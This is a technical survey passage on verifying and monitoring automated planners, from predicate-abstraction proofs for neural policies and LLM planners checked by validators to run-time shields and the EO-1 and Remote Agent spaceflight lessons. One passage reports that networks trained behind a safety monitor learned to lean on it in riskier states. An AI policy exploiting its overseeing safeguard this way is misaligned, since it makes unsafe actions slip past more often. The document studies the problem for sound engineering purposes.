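To check whole sequences of decisions, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by a few yes/no conditions, called predicates. For the rover's battery, two are enough, "at least 20" and "at least 50":

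| Group | Battery level | Drives the model allows | The network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 99 | to A or B | drive |
| B | 20 to 49 | to C, from level 30 up | recharge |
| C (unsafe) | 0 to 19 | none | |

The last column is what the developers hope the network does, and the program has to establish it. Starting from the group that contains the starting states, it takes each action and each possible next group, and asks an SMT solver whether any state in the first group leads to the second under the network's own choice. For a drive from B to C, with b as the battery level before the drive, the question is whether some b satisfies:

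30 ≤ b ≤ 49, b − 30 ≤ 19, score(drive) > score(every other action)

The formula also contains the network's arithmetic, with one constraint for each neuron. If the solver finds no such b, the program records no step from B to C. If the program follows every recorded step without reaching C, the network is safe whichever starting state it begins in. Without the network's scores in the formula, the program would record a step from B to C, and the check would fail.

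Those scores cause most of the difficulty. The networks use rectified linear units, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron splits the problem into two cases. The largest networks in the study had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Vinzent and colleagues avoid most of this work by first letting whole-number quantities take fractional values, so that they can use Marabou, a solver built for neural networks. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. If Marabou returns a fractional value, such as a battery level of 49.6, the program runs Marabou again, once for levels up to 49 and once for levels from 50.

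The test problems for the method were a racing game, stacks of six or eight blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles, and a truck that had to cross a bridge without too heavy a load. The tile puzzle has 362,880 arrangements, and the benchmark adds a counter to each tile that goes up when a move fails. With only ten possible values per counter, there would be 36 trillion states. A program that listed every state the network could reach ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on everything except the racing game. Bounded model checking, which needs a fresh copy of the network for each action, got no further than six actions on the block problems in 12 hours.

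Predicate abstraction proved the block-stacking networks safe, given suitable predicates. For one tile-puzzle network, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. With enough predicates, checking the network could take less time than checking the domain model alone, because a fixed network reaches far fewer states.

In these results, "safe" means only that execution cannot reach an unsafe state. Execution stopped if the network picked an action whose preconditions failed, so a network that got stuck at its first decision would count as safe. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) adds that the method needs access to the network's internals and a formal model of the problem, and that the researchers had supplied the predicates by hand.

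### Finding the predicates automatically

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the last of these limits with the cycle of counterexample and refinement that other model checkers use. A network adds a new kind of false alarm. Suppose the only flaw in the rover's network is that it drives at level 49, although it recharges at every other level below 50. The rover always starts with a level between 80 and 99.

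Because of level 49, the program now records a step from B to C, and it reports that three drives in a row end below 20. It replays them from level 90. The domain model allows the drives to 60, 30 and 0, but the real network would have recharged at 30. Levels 30 and 49 are in the same group, but the network chooses different actions at them, so the program adds the predicate "below 49" to separate them. It also works backwards through the drives and adds the predicate "below 79", because a rover that is below 79 before a drive is below 49 after it.

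A second false alarm, in which two drives appear to end below 20, adds the condition "below 80", which makes the groups fine enough for a proof. The rover drives from the 80 to 99 group into the 50 to 78 group, then into the 20 to 48 group, where the network recharges it to 99. It never reaches level 49, so the flaw does no harm from these starting states.

The researchers ran the program on 27 combinations of problem and network, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 14 safe, found a violation in six, and left seven undecided. These are the times for block-stacking networks that ignore the cost of moves:

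| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 | 4.3 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 8 | 8.1 hours | undecided | undecided |

The general-purpose checker nuXmv, given the same networks as constraints, did not prove any of them safe, but it found all six violations, sometimes much faster. Each violation took at most four actions, so engineers could reasonably run a bounded check first and use the slower method only for networks that pass.

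*Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) added support for applicability filters, which make the queries to the solver harder. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends the same approach to policies made of many decision trees.

The newest extension covers random outcomes. If a block can slip and fall whatever the network does, no policy is perfectly safe, so engineers need to know how likely an unsafe state is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) calculates lower and upper bounds on that probability for the worst starting state. For four blocks and a small network, the program took 18 seconds to place the probability between 37% and 41%. For a network with 64 neurons per layer, it took 2.1 hours and gave a range of 17% to 19%.

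It finished 16 of 32 such analyses within 12 hours. In ten of the 16, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 95%. These results do not contradict the earlier proofs, because the researchers had changed the problems to let chance events threaten safety. The results show that a network can complete its training and still be almost certain to fail from some starting state.

The largest of these networks has 128 hidden neurons, while DeepSeek-R1, a language model that researchers have tested as a planner, has 671 billion parameters. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep* (2024) said it was unclear how to verify large language models at all. For large networks, engineers have to rely on testing the network or checking its output.

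### When a failed run is the policy's fault

Testing needs only the ability to run the policy, so the network can be of any size. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test case x is a starting state together with the random seed that fixes every chance event. The test oracle runs the policy π from there and applies a failure criterion to the record of the run:

O(x, π) = 1 if the run meets the failure criterion, and 0 otherwise

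Some states are unsolvable, so a failed run does not necessarily mean the policy is at fault. Steinmetz and colleagues (2022) therefore count a state as a bug only if the policy fails from it and a better choice exists.

For example, suppose the rover is at site 1, the only place it can recharge, with its battery at level 50. It has to sample site 4 and return, and each drive uses 30 levels. The network drives to site 4 without recharging and arrives with 20 levels, too few to get back. The state just before the drive is a bug, because the rover could have recharged first and finished with 39 levels. The state at site 4, where the failure becomes visible, is not a bug, because no policy could have succeeded from there. Developers can find the decision they need to correct by working back through a failed run to the last state that still had a solution.

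The tester can show that a better choice existed by running a search-based planner from the same state, as AIProbe does in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. A valid plan proves the bug, at least under the domain model. The search may reach its depth limit before finding a plan that exists, so the number of reported bugs is a minimum.

The same idea applies to a policy that reaches the goal at a higher cost than necessary. If cᵖ(s) is the cost of the policy's run from state s and c\*(s) is the lowest possible cost from s, then s is a bug when cᵖ(s) > c\*(s). Testers rarely know c\*(s), but any valid plan from s with a lower cost than cᵖ(s) proves that s is a bug.

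Comparing single actions needs more care, because several can be equally good. If the rover is at site 1 with its brake on and too little charge to reach site 4, it can recharge and then release the brake, or do so in the opposite order. A tester who compared the policy with only one shortest plan would report a false error if the policy chose the other order. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses the K\* planner to list all the shortest plans, collects their first actions, and counts an action as wrong only if it is not in that set. Listing every shortest plan takes a lot of computation, and the number of plans can grow exponentially.

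The tester also has to find states in which the policy fails. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool for learned policies, distinguishes searching through starting conditions from adversarial testing, which feeds the policy misleading observations. On the rover, an adversarial test might raise the battery reading from 48 to 51 and see whether the network drives. If it did, the engineers would learn how accurate the battery sensor has to be, even if the network makes no mistakes when the readings are correct.

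### Language models that write plans

A language model can also produce a complete plan from a written description of the problem. Like a policy, it offers no guarantee that the actions are applicable or that the plan reaches the goal. It also cannot prove that no plan exists.

For years, most plans written by language models were wrong. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) include older models for comparison on 360 problems. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 20. PlanBench, an earlier and widely used test set, had at most five blocks in its block-stacking problems and needed at most 16 actions, whereas the 2025 test set has up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 actions.

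The researchers took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Each language model received the domain and problem in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A problem counted as solved only if the plan validator VAL accepted the plan.

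Three classical planners attempted the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won tracks of the 2023 competition. The researchers also repeated every test with names replaced by random strings. For the rover, "release brake requires arm stowed" might become "xq7 requires bz2". This doesn't affect classical planners, because they use names only as labels.

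| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for problems of this kind. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one that GPT-5 produced for an elevator problem had 1,729.

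Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best classical planner is less secure, because it comes largely from Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies. The model solved 44 problems there and Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu leads by 211 to 201. In the planetary rover domain, which is the closest to the running example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 34. Engineers would therefore learn little from the total about whether a language model suits their machine.

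The effect of random names is also hard to interpret from the totals alone. In its recorded reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure, so it may still have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it never identified the other four, and in those it solved only seven fewer problems in total with random names. It solved four more transport problems with random names than with normal ones. Random names shouldn't make problems easier, so a difference of a few problems in one domain may be chance.

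The classical planners also need far less hardware. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. The comparison covers only problems in which any valid plan will do. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

For assurance, the 115 problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve matter as much as the 245 it did. A sound planner returns no plan when it fails, but a language model can return an invalid plan that nobody could distinguish from a valid one without VAL.

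### Putting the language model inside a sound system

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes pairing a language model with external checkers. The model proposes a plan, and if the checkers find a fault, they send back a description of it and the model tries again. One checker can be a plan validator, and others can check specific requirements, such as the rule that every "deploy arm" needs a "stow arm" before the next drive.

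Every plan that leaves this loop has passed every check. If the checkers are sound, the guarantee is the same as for an unverified classical planner with a validator, and it doesn't depend on the language model. Errors in the domain model and missing requirements still go undetected.

The loop may also never produce a plan. If one attempt succeeds 68% of the time, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.7% of the time. If the model fails on the same problems every time, the figure stays at 68%. Corrêa and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem, so their results do not show which figure is closer. To find out, the engineers would need to run the whole loop on typical requests, with the rover's real time limit.

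Another approach uses an ordinary search to plan and has the language model write only the heuristic, the function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp did this in an earlier paper, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), with heuristics written in Python. The search still applies only actions whose preconditions hold, and still tests the goal. The heuristic only determines which states the search examines first. If the rover's heuristic wrongly favours states with the arm out, the planner wastes time on them but does not return an invalid plan.

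This holds only if the generated code does nothing except return a number. Code that accidentally changed the state while examining it could make the search accept an invalid plan, so the planner should give the code a copy of the state, or a validator should check the result. If the heuristic may also label states as hopeless, the search discards those states, and one wrong label can remove the only route to the goal. The planner may then report that no plan exists. A heuristic that overestimates can also invalidate the planner's guarantee of an optimal plan, which is why *LeanPlan* asks the language model for a proof as well.

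The heuristic has a practical advantage over a loop of proposals because a language model can write it once for a domain, and the planner can then use it on thousands of problems without calling the model again. Developers can also read the code, test it and keep it fixed between releases.

In the third design, the language model translates an operator's request into a formal problem, and a classical planner solves it. LLM+P (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. The plan is guaranteed to be correct for the formal problem, which may differ from what the operator asked for. If the request is "sample site 4 and come back" and the translation leaves out the return, the planner produces its usual five actions. The validator accepts them, and the rover stays at site 4.

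No check against the formal problem can find this error, because the error is in the problem itself. The engineers can reduce the risk by having the language model translate only the goal. The rover's sensors can supply the starting state, and the engineers can write the domain model. A simple program, rather than another language model, can then turn the formal goal back into text such as "site 4 sampled; final position: anywhere" for the operator to confirm.

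### A language model as the checker

A second language model can be asked to check the plans without a formal domain model. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. Results from Corrêa and colleagues show that the claim about planning no longer holds, and they give some reason to doubt the claim about verification. To write a valid plan of 200 actions, a model has to keep track of what each action changes, and checking a plan takes the same skill.

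But a planner can choose an easy route, while a checker has to follow whatever plan it receives. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which makes the state easy to track. A checker can't count on receiving such a plan. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues also found that language models' agreement with human judges was near chance. That is discouraging, although the models were older and were judging actions in generated domain models rather than plans.

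A small error rate does more damage in a loop than in a single check. Suppose a proposed plan is valid with probability q, and the checker accepts every valid plan but also a share α of the invalid ones. If attempts are independent and the loop runs until the checker accepts something, the share of accepted plans that are invalid is:

(1 − q)α / [(1 − q)α + q]

For a checker that wrongly accepts one invalid plan in ten, this gives:

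| Chance that a proposed plan is valid | Accepted plans that are invalid |
|---|---|
| 68% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0 (no plan exists) | 100% |

The loop submits plans until the checker accepts one, so errors are concentrated on the hardest problems, where more of the proposals are invalid. Lowering α to one in 100 would still leave half of the accepted plans in the third row invalid. A sound validator has an α of zero, so none of the plans it accepts are invalid, however poor the proposals are.

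Engineers can measure α when they have reliable answers to compare against. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* gets these answers from planning tools, which compute the applicable actions in a state, the state that follows an action, and whether the goal holds. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker to test a language model's claims that a state is unsafe or an action is poor. For the rover, the engineers could collect 300 invalid plans written by the proposing model. If the checker rejected all 300, they could conclude with 95% confidence that α is below 1%. Invalid plans made by deleting a random action from valid ones would be a weaker test, because their faults may be easier to spot.

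All of this requires a formal domain model, and anyone who has one can run VAL instead. A language model is most useful for checking things that nobody has formalized, such as whether a route crosses a cable missing from the rover's domain model. Its error rate is also hardest to measure on these checks, because only people can supply the right answers. The safest arrangement is to run the language model after the validator and let it only reject plans. It then cannot approve a plan that the validator would have rejected, but each false alarm discards a valid plan.

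## Limits enforced while the plan is carried out

A validator approves a plan before the rover moves, so it must rely on predictions of how much charge each drive will use. During the drives, the rover can compare those predictions with its sensor readings. A run-time monitor checks actions during execution and blocks or replaces any that would break a limit. It doesn't depend on how the planner chose the action, so the same monitor works for a search-based planner, a neural network or a language model.

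When the monitor blocks an action, the machine still has to do something. Engineers therefore add a fallback, a simple behaviour verified in advance, and a switching rule that decides when the fallback takes over. If the monitor, fallback and switching rule are correct and receive correct information, the planner can remain unverified.

### The recoverable set

The limits must block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that would break a requirement immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

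The recoverable set, R, contains every state from which the fallback would keep the machine within its requirements if it took over immediately. The monitor allows an action only if, for every outcome the action could have:

- the requirements hold throughout the action, and
- the state after the action is in R.

If the machine starts in R, no sequence of actions can break a requirement, however long it is. When the monitor allows an action, the machine stays within its requirements and ends in R, where the fallback is still available. When the monitor blocks an action, the fallback takes over from a state in R, which is safe by definition. The same reasoning applies to each later action.

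R is an invariant, like the rule about the brake and the arm, but the monitor enforces it even if the domain model does not. The monitor only has to check the possible outcomes of the next action, so the size of the planner's state space hardly matters.

### A battery limit for the rover

Suppose the rover's fallback is to stow its arm, set its brake and run only its heaters until the sun has recharged the battery. This needs at most 12 battery levels, and the engineers add a margin of 3. If the battery is at level b and an action should use c levels, the monitor refuses the action when

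b − c < 15

In the loop of sites 5 to 8, each drive uses 10 levels in the model. The planner does not account for the limit and plans all four drives from level 54. If the model is right, the monitor allows three drives, which leave the rover at levels 44, 34 and 24. It blocks the fourth, which would leave the rover at 14, and the rover waits at site 8 until it has recharged.

With the limit, the rover can make eight of these drives on a full battery (level 99) without recharging, instead of nine.

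### When the cost estimate is wrong

On sand, each drive really uses 14 levels, while the monitor still expects 10. The outcome then depends on a single level of charge at the start:

| | Start | At site 6 | At site 7 | At site 8 | Enough for the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 54 | 54 | 40 | 26 | 12 | Yes, exactly |
| Starting at 53 | 53 | 39 | 25 | 11 | No |

In the second row, the monitor allows the drive from site 7 because it predicts that 15 battery levels will remain. The rover arrives with 11. The monitor blocks the next drive and starts the fallback, but the battery may run out before the sun recharges it.

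The limit is certain to hold only if no action uses more than 3 levels above its estimate. The sand adds 4, so the limit fails when a drive starts at level 25. The rover keeps enough charge if it starts at 26 or above, and the monitor refuses any drive that starts at 24 or below. Engineers could easily miss a failure that occurs at only one starting level in testing.

The monitor reads the battery again before each drive, so errors in its estimates do not accumulate. A plan for the whole loop would underestimate the charge needed on sand by 16 levels, but the monitor's margin has to cover only the 4-level error from one drive. However, a fixed margin does not suit drives of different lengths. If sand increased battery use in the same proportion on a drive expected to use 30 levels, that drive would use 42, or 12 more than expected. The engineers should therefore make the margin proportional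 to the estimated battery use, or give the monitor the highest use they have measured. The margin must also cover any error in the battery reading.

### Switches and filters

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, a simple verified one and a switch between them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force research programme that uses this architecture for satellites inspecting other satellites at close range. A neural network chooses how to fire the thrusters. If its command would keep the satellite within a safe set of states, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, a verified backup controller takes over.

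Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as with the rover's 15 levels, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller during the flight to check whether it would still keep the satellite safe. With simulation, engineers don't have to describe the whole set beforehand, but the monitor must finish the simulation before the satellite has to act.

A switch discards the planner's command completely. Hobbs and colleagues also use a filter that looks for the permitted command u closest to the desired command u_des, by minimizing

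‖u_des − u‖²

If the rover's planner commands a speed of 8 centimetres a second where the limit is 5, a filter slows the rover to 5, while a switch might stop it. Filters suit quantities such as speed and thrust, but the programme needs a switch for choices such as whether to drive to site 4 or stay put, because there is no useful command in between. It also needs a switch for some limits, such as total fuel use, that engineers cannot write in the mathematical form the filter requires.

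The combined system enforces 14 constraints on such things as distance from other satellites, temperature and battery charge. In the prototype interface, operators can change the limits, rank them by priority or switch some off. A safety claim therefore has to specify which settings it covers. The evidence so far comes from simulations and laboratory tests, because the inspection mission is hypothetical.

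ASTM F3269, a standard for aircraft, describes a similar arrangement, in which a monitor can transfer control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. The argument for the recoverable set R requires engineers to show that the fallback works from every state in R, even under the worst conditions the claim covers. They must also show that the monitor detects the edge of R early enough for the switch and the fallback to act, and that no fault in the planner can disable the monitor, the switch or the fallback.

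### Shields computed from a model

Engineers can also compute the monitor and its fallback from a model instead of designing them by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues call the result a shield. They combine a requirement in temporal logic with a simplified model of how the machine's surroundings can behave. This forms a game in which the surroundings can do anything the model allows and the shield selects the actions. A program then finds all the states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, whatever the surroundings do. This winning region is the largest recoverable set that the model supports.

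One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The game has 602 states. The computed shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow could fill it from 94 litres to 100. When the level gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain in the three seconds after the valve closes.

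A shield's model can leave out anything that does not affect the requirement. For a limit on the rover's arm, brake and battery, the model would need to include those three and the site, because drives differ in length. It would have 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 states, compared with over a billion in the full model.

Engineers can place the shield before the planner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe ones. A shield placed after the planner also works with an already trained network. In either position, the shield blocks an action only if, under the model, the surroundings could then make a violation unavoidable. A cruder model allows more possibilities, so the shield blocks more actions.

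The proof applies only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the tank example, as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action. Engineers should treat such an event as an alarm and have a separate fallback ready.

Training a network behind a monitor can also make the network less safe on its own. Hobbs and colleagues report that networks came to depend on the monitor to take over in riskier states unless training penalized them for its interventions. Suppose a monitor misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If the network proposes an unsafe action in one decision in 10,000, one gets past the monitor every 10 million decisions on average. If the network has learned to rely on the monitor and proposes one in every ten decisions, one gets past every 10,000 decisions.

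### Four layers on Earth Observer 1

NASA's Earth Observer 1 satellite shows how engineers applied such limits to a planner in orbit. The planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes. An executive expanded them into commands and reacted within seconds, and the satellite's original flight software carried the commands out. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, list the safeguards against two of the hazards that specialists identified:

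| Layer | Instrument left on too long | Instruments exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check where the satellite points while covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedule turns only while covers are closed |
| Executive | Switch off an instrument that has been on too long | Block turns while covers are open |
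| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Enter safe mode if an open instrument points near the sun |

In safe mode, the satellite stabilizes itself and waits for instructions from the ground. The engineers did not want to rely on this last layer, because they knew it might not catch every hazard.

The layers were only partly independent, because some of the executive's checks came from the planner's model. The flight software was older and protected the satellite against commands from any source. According to NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the planner and executive also ran on the data recorder's processor instead of the main one. Ground staff could cut off their commands at a single software bridge.

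The executive's protection also had a gap. It normally checked the satellite's state before each command, confirmed that the satellite had received it, and later checked its effect. Some sensor data arrived too slowly for these checks, so the engineers omitted several of them for time-critical commands.

### Tests of the safeguards

The tests concentrated on safety, because the team could tolerate a missed image but not damage to the satellite. Even two values for each test parameter gave more than 68 billion combinations, and each run took a few hours. Cichy and colleagues therefore started from a typical week of operations and varied it. They drew some values at random and took others from the edges of the normal and acceptable ranges. The simulator also changed the effects of commands and introduced unexpected events at any point in a run.

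A separate safety monitor checked the results. Its developers worked without knowledge of the planner's or the executive's model. The monitor read the actual commands and tracked each safety rule with a small state machine. But its rules came from the same reviews as the models, so it could not detect a hazard that the reviewers had overlooked.

Before a version could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for a simulated year on ordinary workstations, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds. Even if the simulation is perfect, a failure-free year supports an upper limit of only about three failures a year, according to the statistical bound for failure-free runs.

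By July 2005, less than two years after the full software was installed, about 25 anomalies had occurred in orbit. Some came from operators' actions, so not all are comparable with test failures. The most common cause was an error in the planner's or executive's model. According to NASA JPL, many of these errors had escaped testing because the simulators were based on wrong assumptions about the satellite.

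The team also introduced the software in stages, which Chien, Cichy and colleagues describe in *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*. They planned to run the executive alone at first, with its commands blocked, and then to send up plans made on the ground. In the next stage, called shadow operation, the planner would receive real data from the satellite, but the software bridge would block its commands while engineers reviewed them. This tests the planner against real sensors without risk, but cannot show how the satellite would respond to its commands.

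### Safe but unsuccessful

A monitor that keeps a machine safe can also stop it from doing its job. The mission lost images in four of the 25 anomalies. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes two cases in which a safeguard or a model constraint stopped the satellite from sending data.

In July 2004, the executive kept the radio transceiver from switching on because its voltage reading was wrong. The reading could be correct only when the transceiver was already on, so the check could never pass. The testbed had no transceiver, and its simulator always supplied the "on" values. The executive also blocked the erasure of the stored images because the satellite had not yet sent them, which protected the data until operators started the transmission by hand.

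In January 2005, operators switched the transceiver on for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the transceiver to change only from off to on or from on to off. The next scheduled contact began by switching the transceiver on, which conflicted with its current state, so the planner deleted that contact. The planner did not restore the contact after the operators switched the transceiver off again.

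The engineers removed the faulty constraint in both cases, which was safe because neither constraint was needed to protect the satellite. When a limit is necessary, engineers can give it to the planner as well. If the rover's planner includes the 15-level limit, it can schedule a recharge before the last drive so that the rover doesn't stop at site 8. The engineers should also count the monitor's refusals during testing, because a rover that keeps stopping can fail its mission without ever breaking a safety rule.

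### When stopping is dangerous

The argument depends on a fallback that does no harm. Earth Observer 1 could wait in safe mode, but a satellite approaching another keeps moving when its engines are off. Hobbs and colleagues report that in 2005, after a series of faults, NASA's DART spacecraft collided with the satellite it was supposed to meet.

Engineers can sometimes create a fallback by restricting the route. One constraint in Hobbs and colleagues' programme allows only paths on which the satellite would go an extended period without hitting its neighbour if its thrusters failed. The satellite can also wait on elliptical paths around its neighbour that need no fuel and avoid a collision. These restrictions may rule out faster approaches.

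During some parts of a mission, such as the final seconds of a landing, there may be no safe way to stop or turn back. The recoverable set then excludes states the mission has to pass through. Engineers have to change the mission or get stronger evidence that the planner itself will act correctly during that period.

### Misleading sensors

The planner and the monitor often use the same sensors, so a sensor error can affect both. In the earlier example, where the motor reports a jammed arm as stowed, the monitor would also allow the drive. Verifying the monitor's code does not prevent this, because the code gives the correct answer for the incorrect state it receives.

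Earth Observer 1 had two false readings that did no damage. In April 2004, a timing bug in the flight software caused the executive to record an image-processing step as failed. The executive blocked one analysis that depended on the step, and the planner cancelled another. In February 2005, a burst of processor activity delayed the report that an instrument cover had closed, so the executive sent the command again. In both cases the executive treated a success as a failure, whereas treating a failure as a success could have let a dangerous command through.

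Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one reading. One instrument's cover, for example, had both an open/closed signal and a measurement of how far it had opened. The rover could similarly combine the motor's report with a photograph of the arm and treat any disagreement as "arm deployed", though this would cause more unnecessary stops. The two readings must also be able to fail separately. In the February case, a second reading handled by the same busy processor might have been just as late.

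### Harm from a series of permitted actions

The proof for the recoverable set covers sequences of any length, so no sequence of permitted actions can violate a requirement that the monitor represents correctly. Permitted actions can still cause harm that depends on something missing from the monitor's description of the state.

Suppose a monitor only checks that an instrument is never on for more than 19 minutes at a time. A plan could switch it on for 19 minutes, off for one, and on for another 19. Each period is within the limit, but the instrument may overheat because it had only a minute to cool. The flight software on Earth Observer 1 avoided this problem by also measuring the temperature of its Hyperion instrument and shutting the instrument down if it exceeded a maximum.

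If no sensor measures the harm directly, the monitor needs a record of past actions, such as how many minutes the instrument has been on during the last hour. The water-tank shield keeps a similar record of how recently the valve changed. A counter with 60 values would raise the rover shield's state count from 4,000 to 240,000, which a computer can still check easily. But engineers can add counters only for harms they have thought of, so they need the specialists' list of hazards before they design the monitor.

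## What planners in operation have shown

Very few planners have controlled a spacecraft without a person approving each plan. Besides the one on the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1), the best documented are the Remote Agent, which controlled Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999, and the planner on NASA's Mars rover Perseverance, which has been in regular use since October 2023. Engineers tested both at length beforehand, but some faults in each appeared only in operation.

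### The Remote Agent's flight

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the agent had only two goals, which were to work on determining the spacecraft's orbit for an hour every day and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner turned these into a schedule of turns, asteroid photographs and periods of thrust.

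The first search worried the team because the planner backtracked far more than it had in a ground test the day before. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets turned out to differ from the one on the ground, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The planner produced a correct plan, and it also replanned successfully after engineers simulated a stuck camera switch.

At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that the agent had not switched off the ion engine as expected. The executive, which carries out plans, had stopped, but the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were working normally. Operators collected diagnostic data and ended the experiment, which had by then met about 70% of its objectives.

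The cause was a deadlock between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Each thread was waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Before going to sleep, a thread checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. The fault appeared only if a signal arrived between the check and the sleep:

| Order | First thread | Second thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the counter and finds no new signal | |
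| 2 | | Sends a signal, which raises the counter |
| 3 | Goes to sleep until the next signal | |
| 4 | | Waits for a signal from the first thread |

A signal that arrives before the check keeps the first thread awake, and one that arrives after the thread has gone to sleep wakes it. A critical section prevents the signal from arriving between the check and the sleep by making them a single step that nothing can interrupt.

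This deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. Those runs were weak evidence about the flight because testers did not control the order in which threads ran, and that order is very sensitive to the computer's other work. A plan validator could not have found the fault either, because it was in the code that carried out the plan.

The team wrote a repair within hours, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought that it needed more testing and that the deadlock was unlikely to recur. The decision followed an established practice. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe a board that reviewed 66 proposed changes in the months before the flight and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Each repair would have replaced a tested program with a less tested one, so the board often left a bug in place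 and restricted the scenario to avoid triggering it.

On 21 May, the agent ran a new six-hour scenario and met the remaining objectives. In another fault during this run, a message about the engine's state never reached the agent. The agent's record of the engine was then wrong, but this happened to do no harm.

NASA could therefore report that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as generating a plan on board and replanning after a failure, so an agent could meet them all and still fail often.

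### What the formal analysis had covered

In 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues found the same kind of error in another part of the executive when they checked its core services with the model checker Spin (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). These services let a task lock a property it needed, such as "camera on", so that no other task could change it. A background process watched for locked properties that no longer held.

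Spin found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. In one, the background process could miss a change that happened after it checked but before it went to sleep, just as the thread did in flight. The researchers suggested fixing this with a critical section.

The researchers' analysis did not cover the code that failed in flight, because developers wrote that code after the analysis ended. They had been assigned only to evaluate the technique, and they lacked the resources to verify the whole executive. They spent about 12 person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model, and about a week on the verification itself. Each run of Spin took at most 20 seconds.

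After the deadlock, the same group tested whether model checking could have found it. One team read the executive's code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second team built a small model of these lines without being told where the suspected error was. Spin found the deadlock within two days of the group receiving the code.

The exercise was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognized the pattern from 1997. This suggests that after the first discovery, the developers could have searched all later code for places where a thread checks a counter and then sleeps, which would have taken less work than a full analysis.

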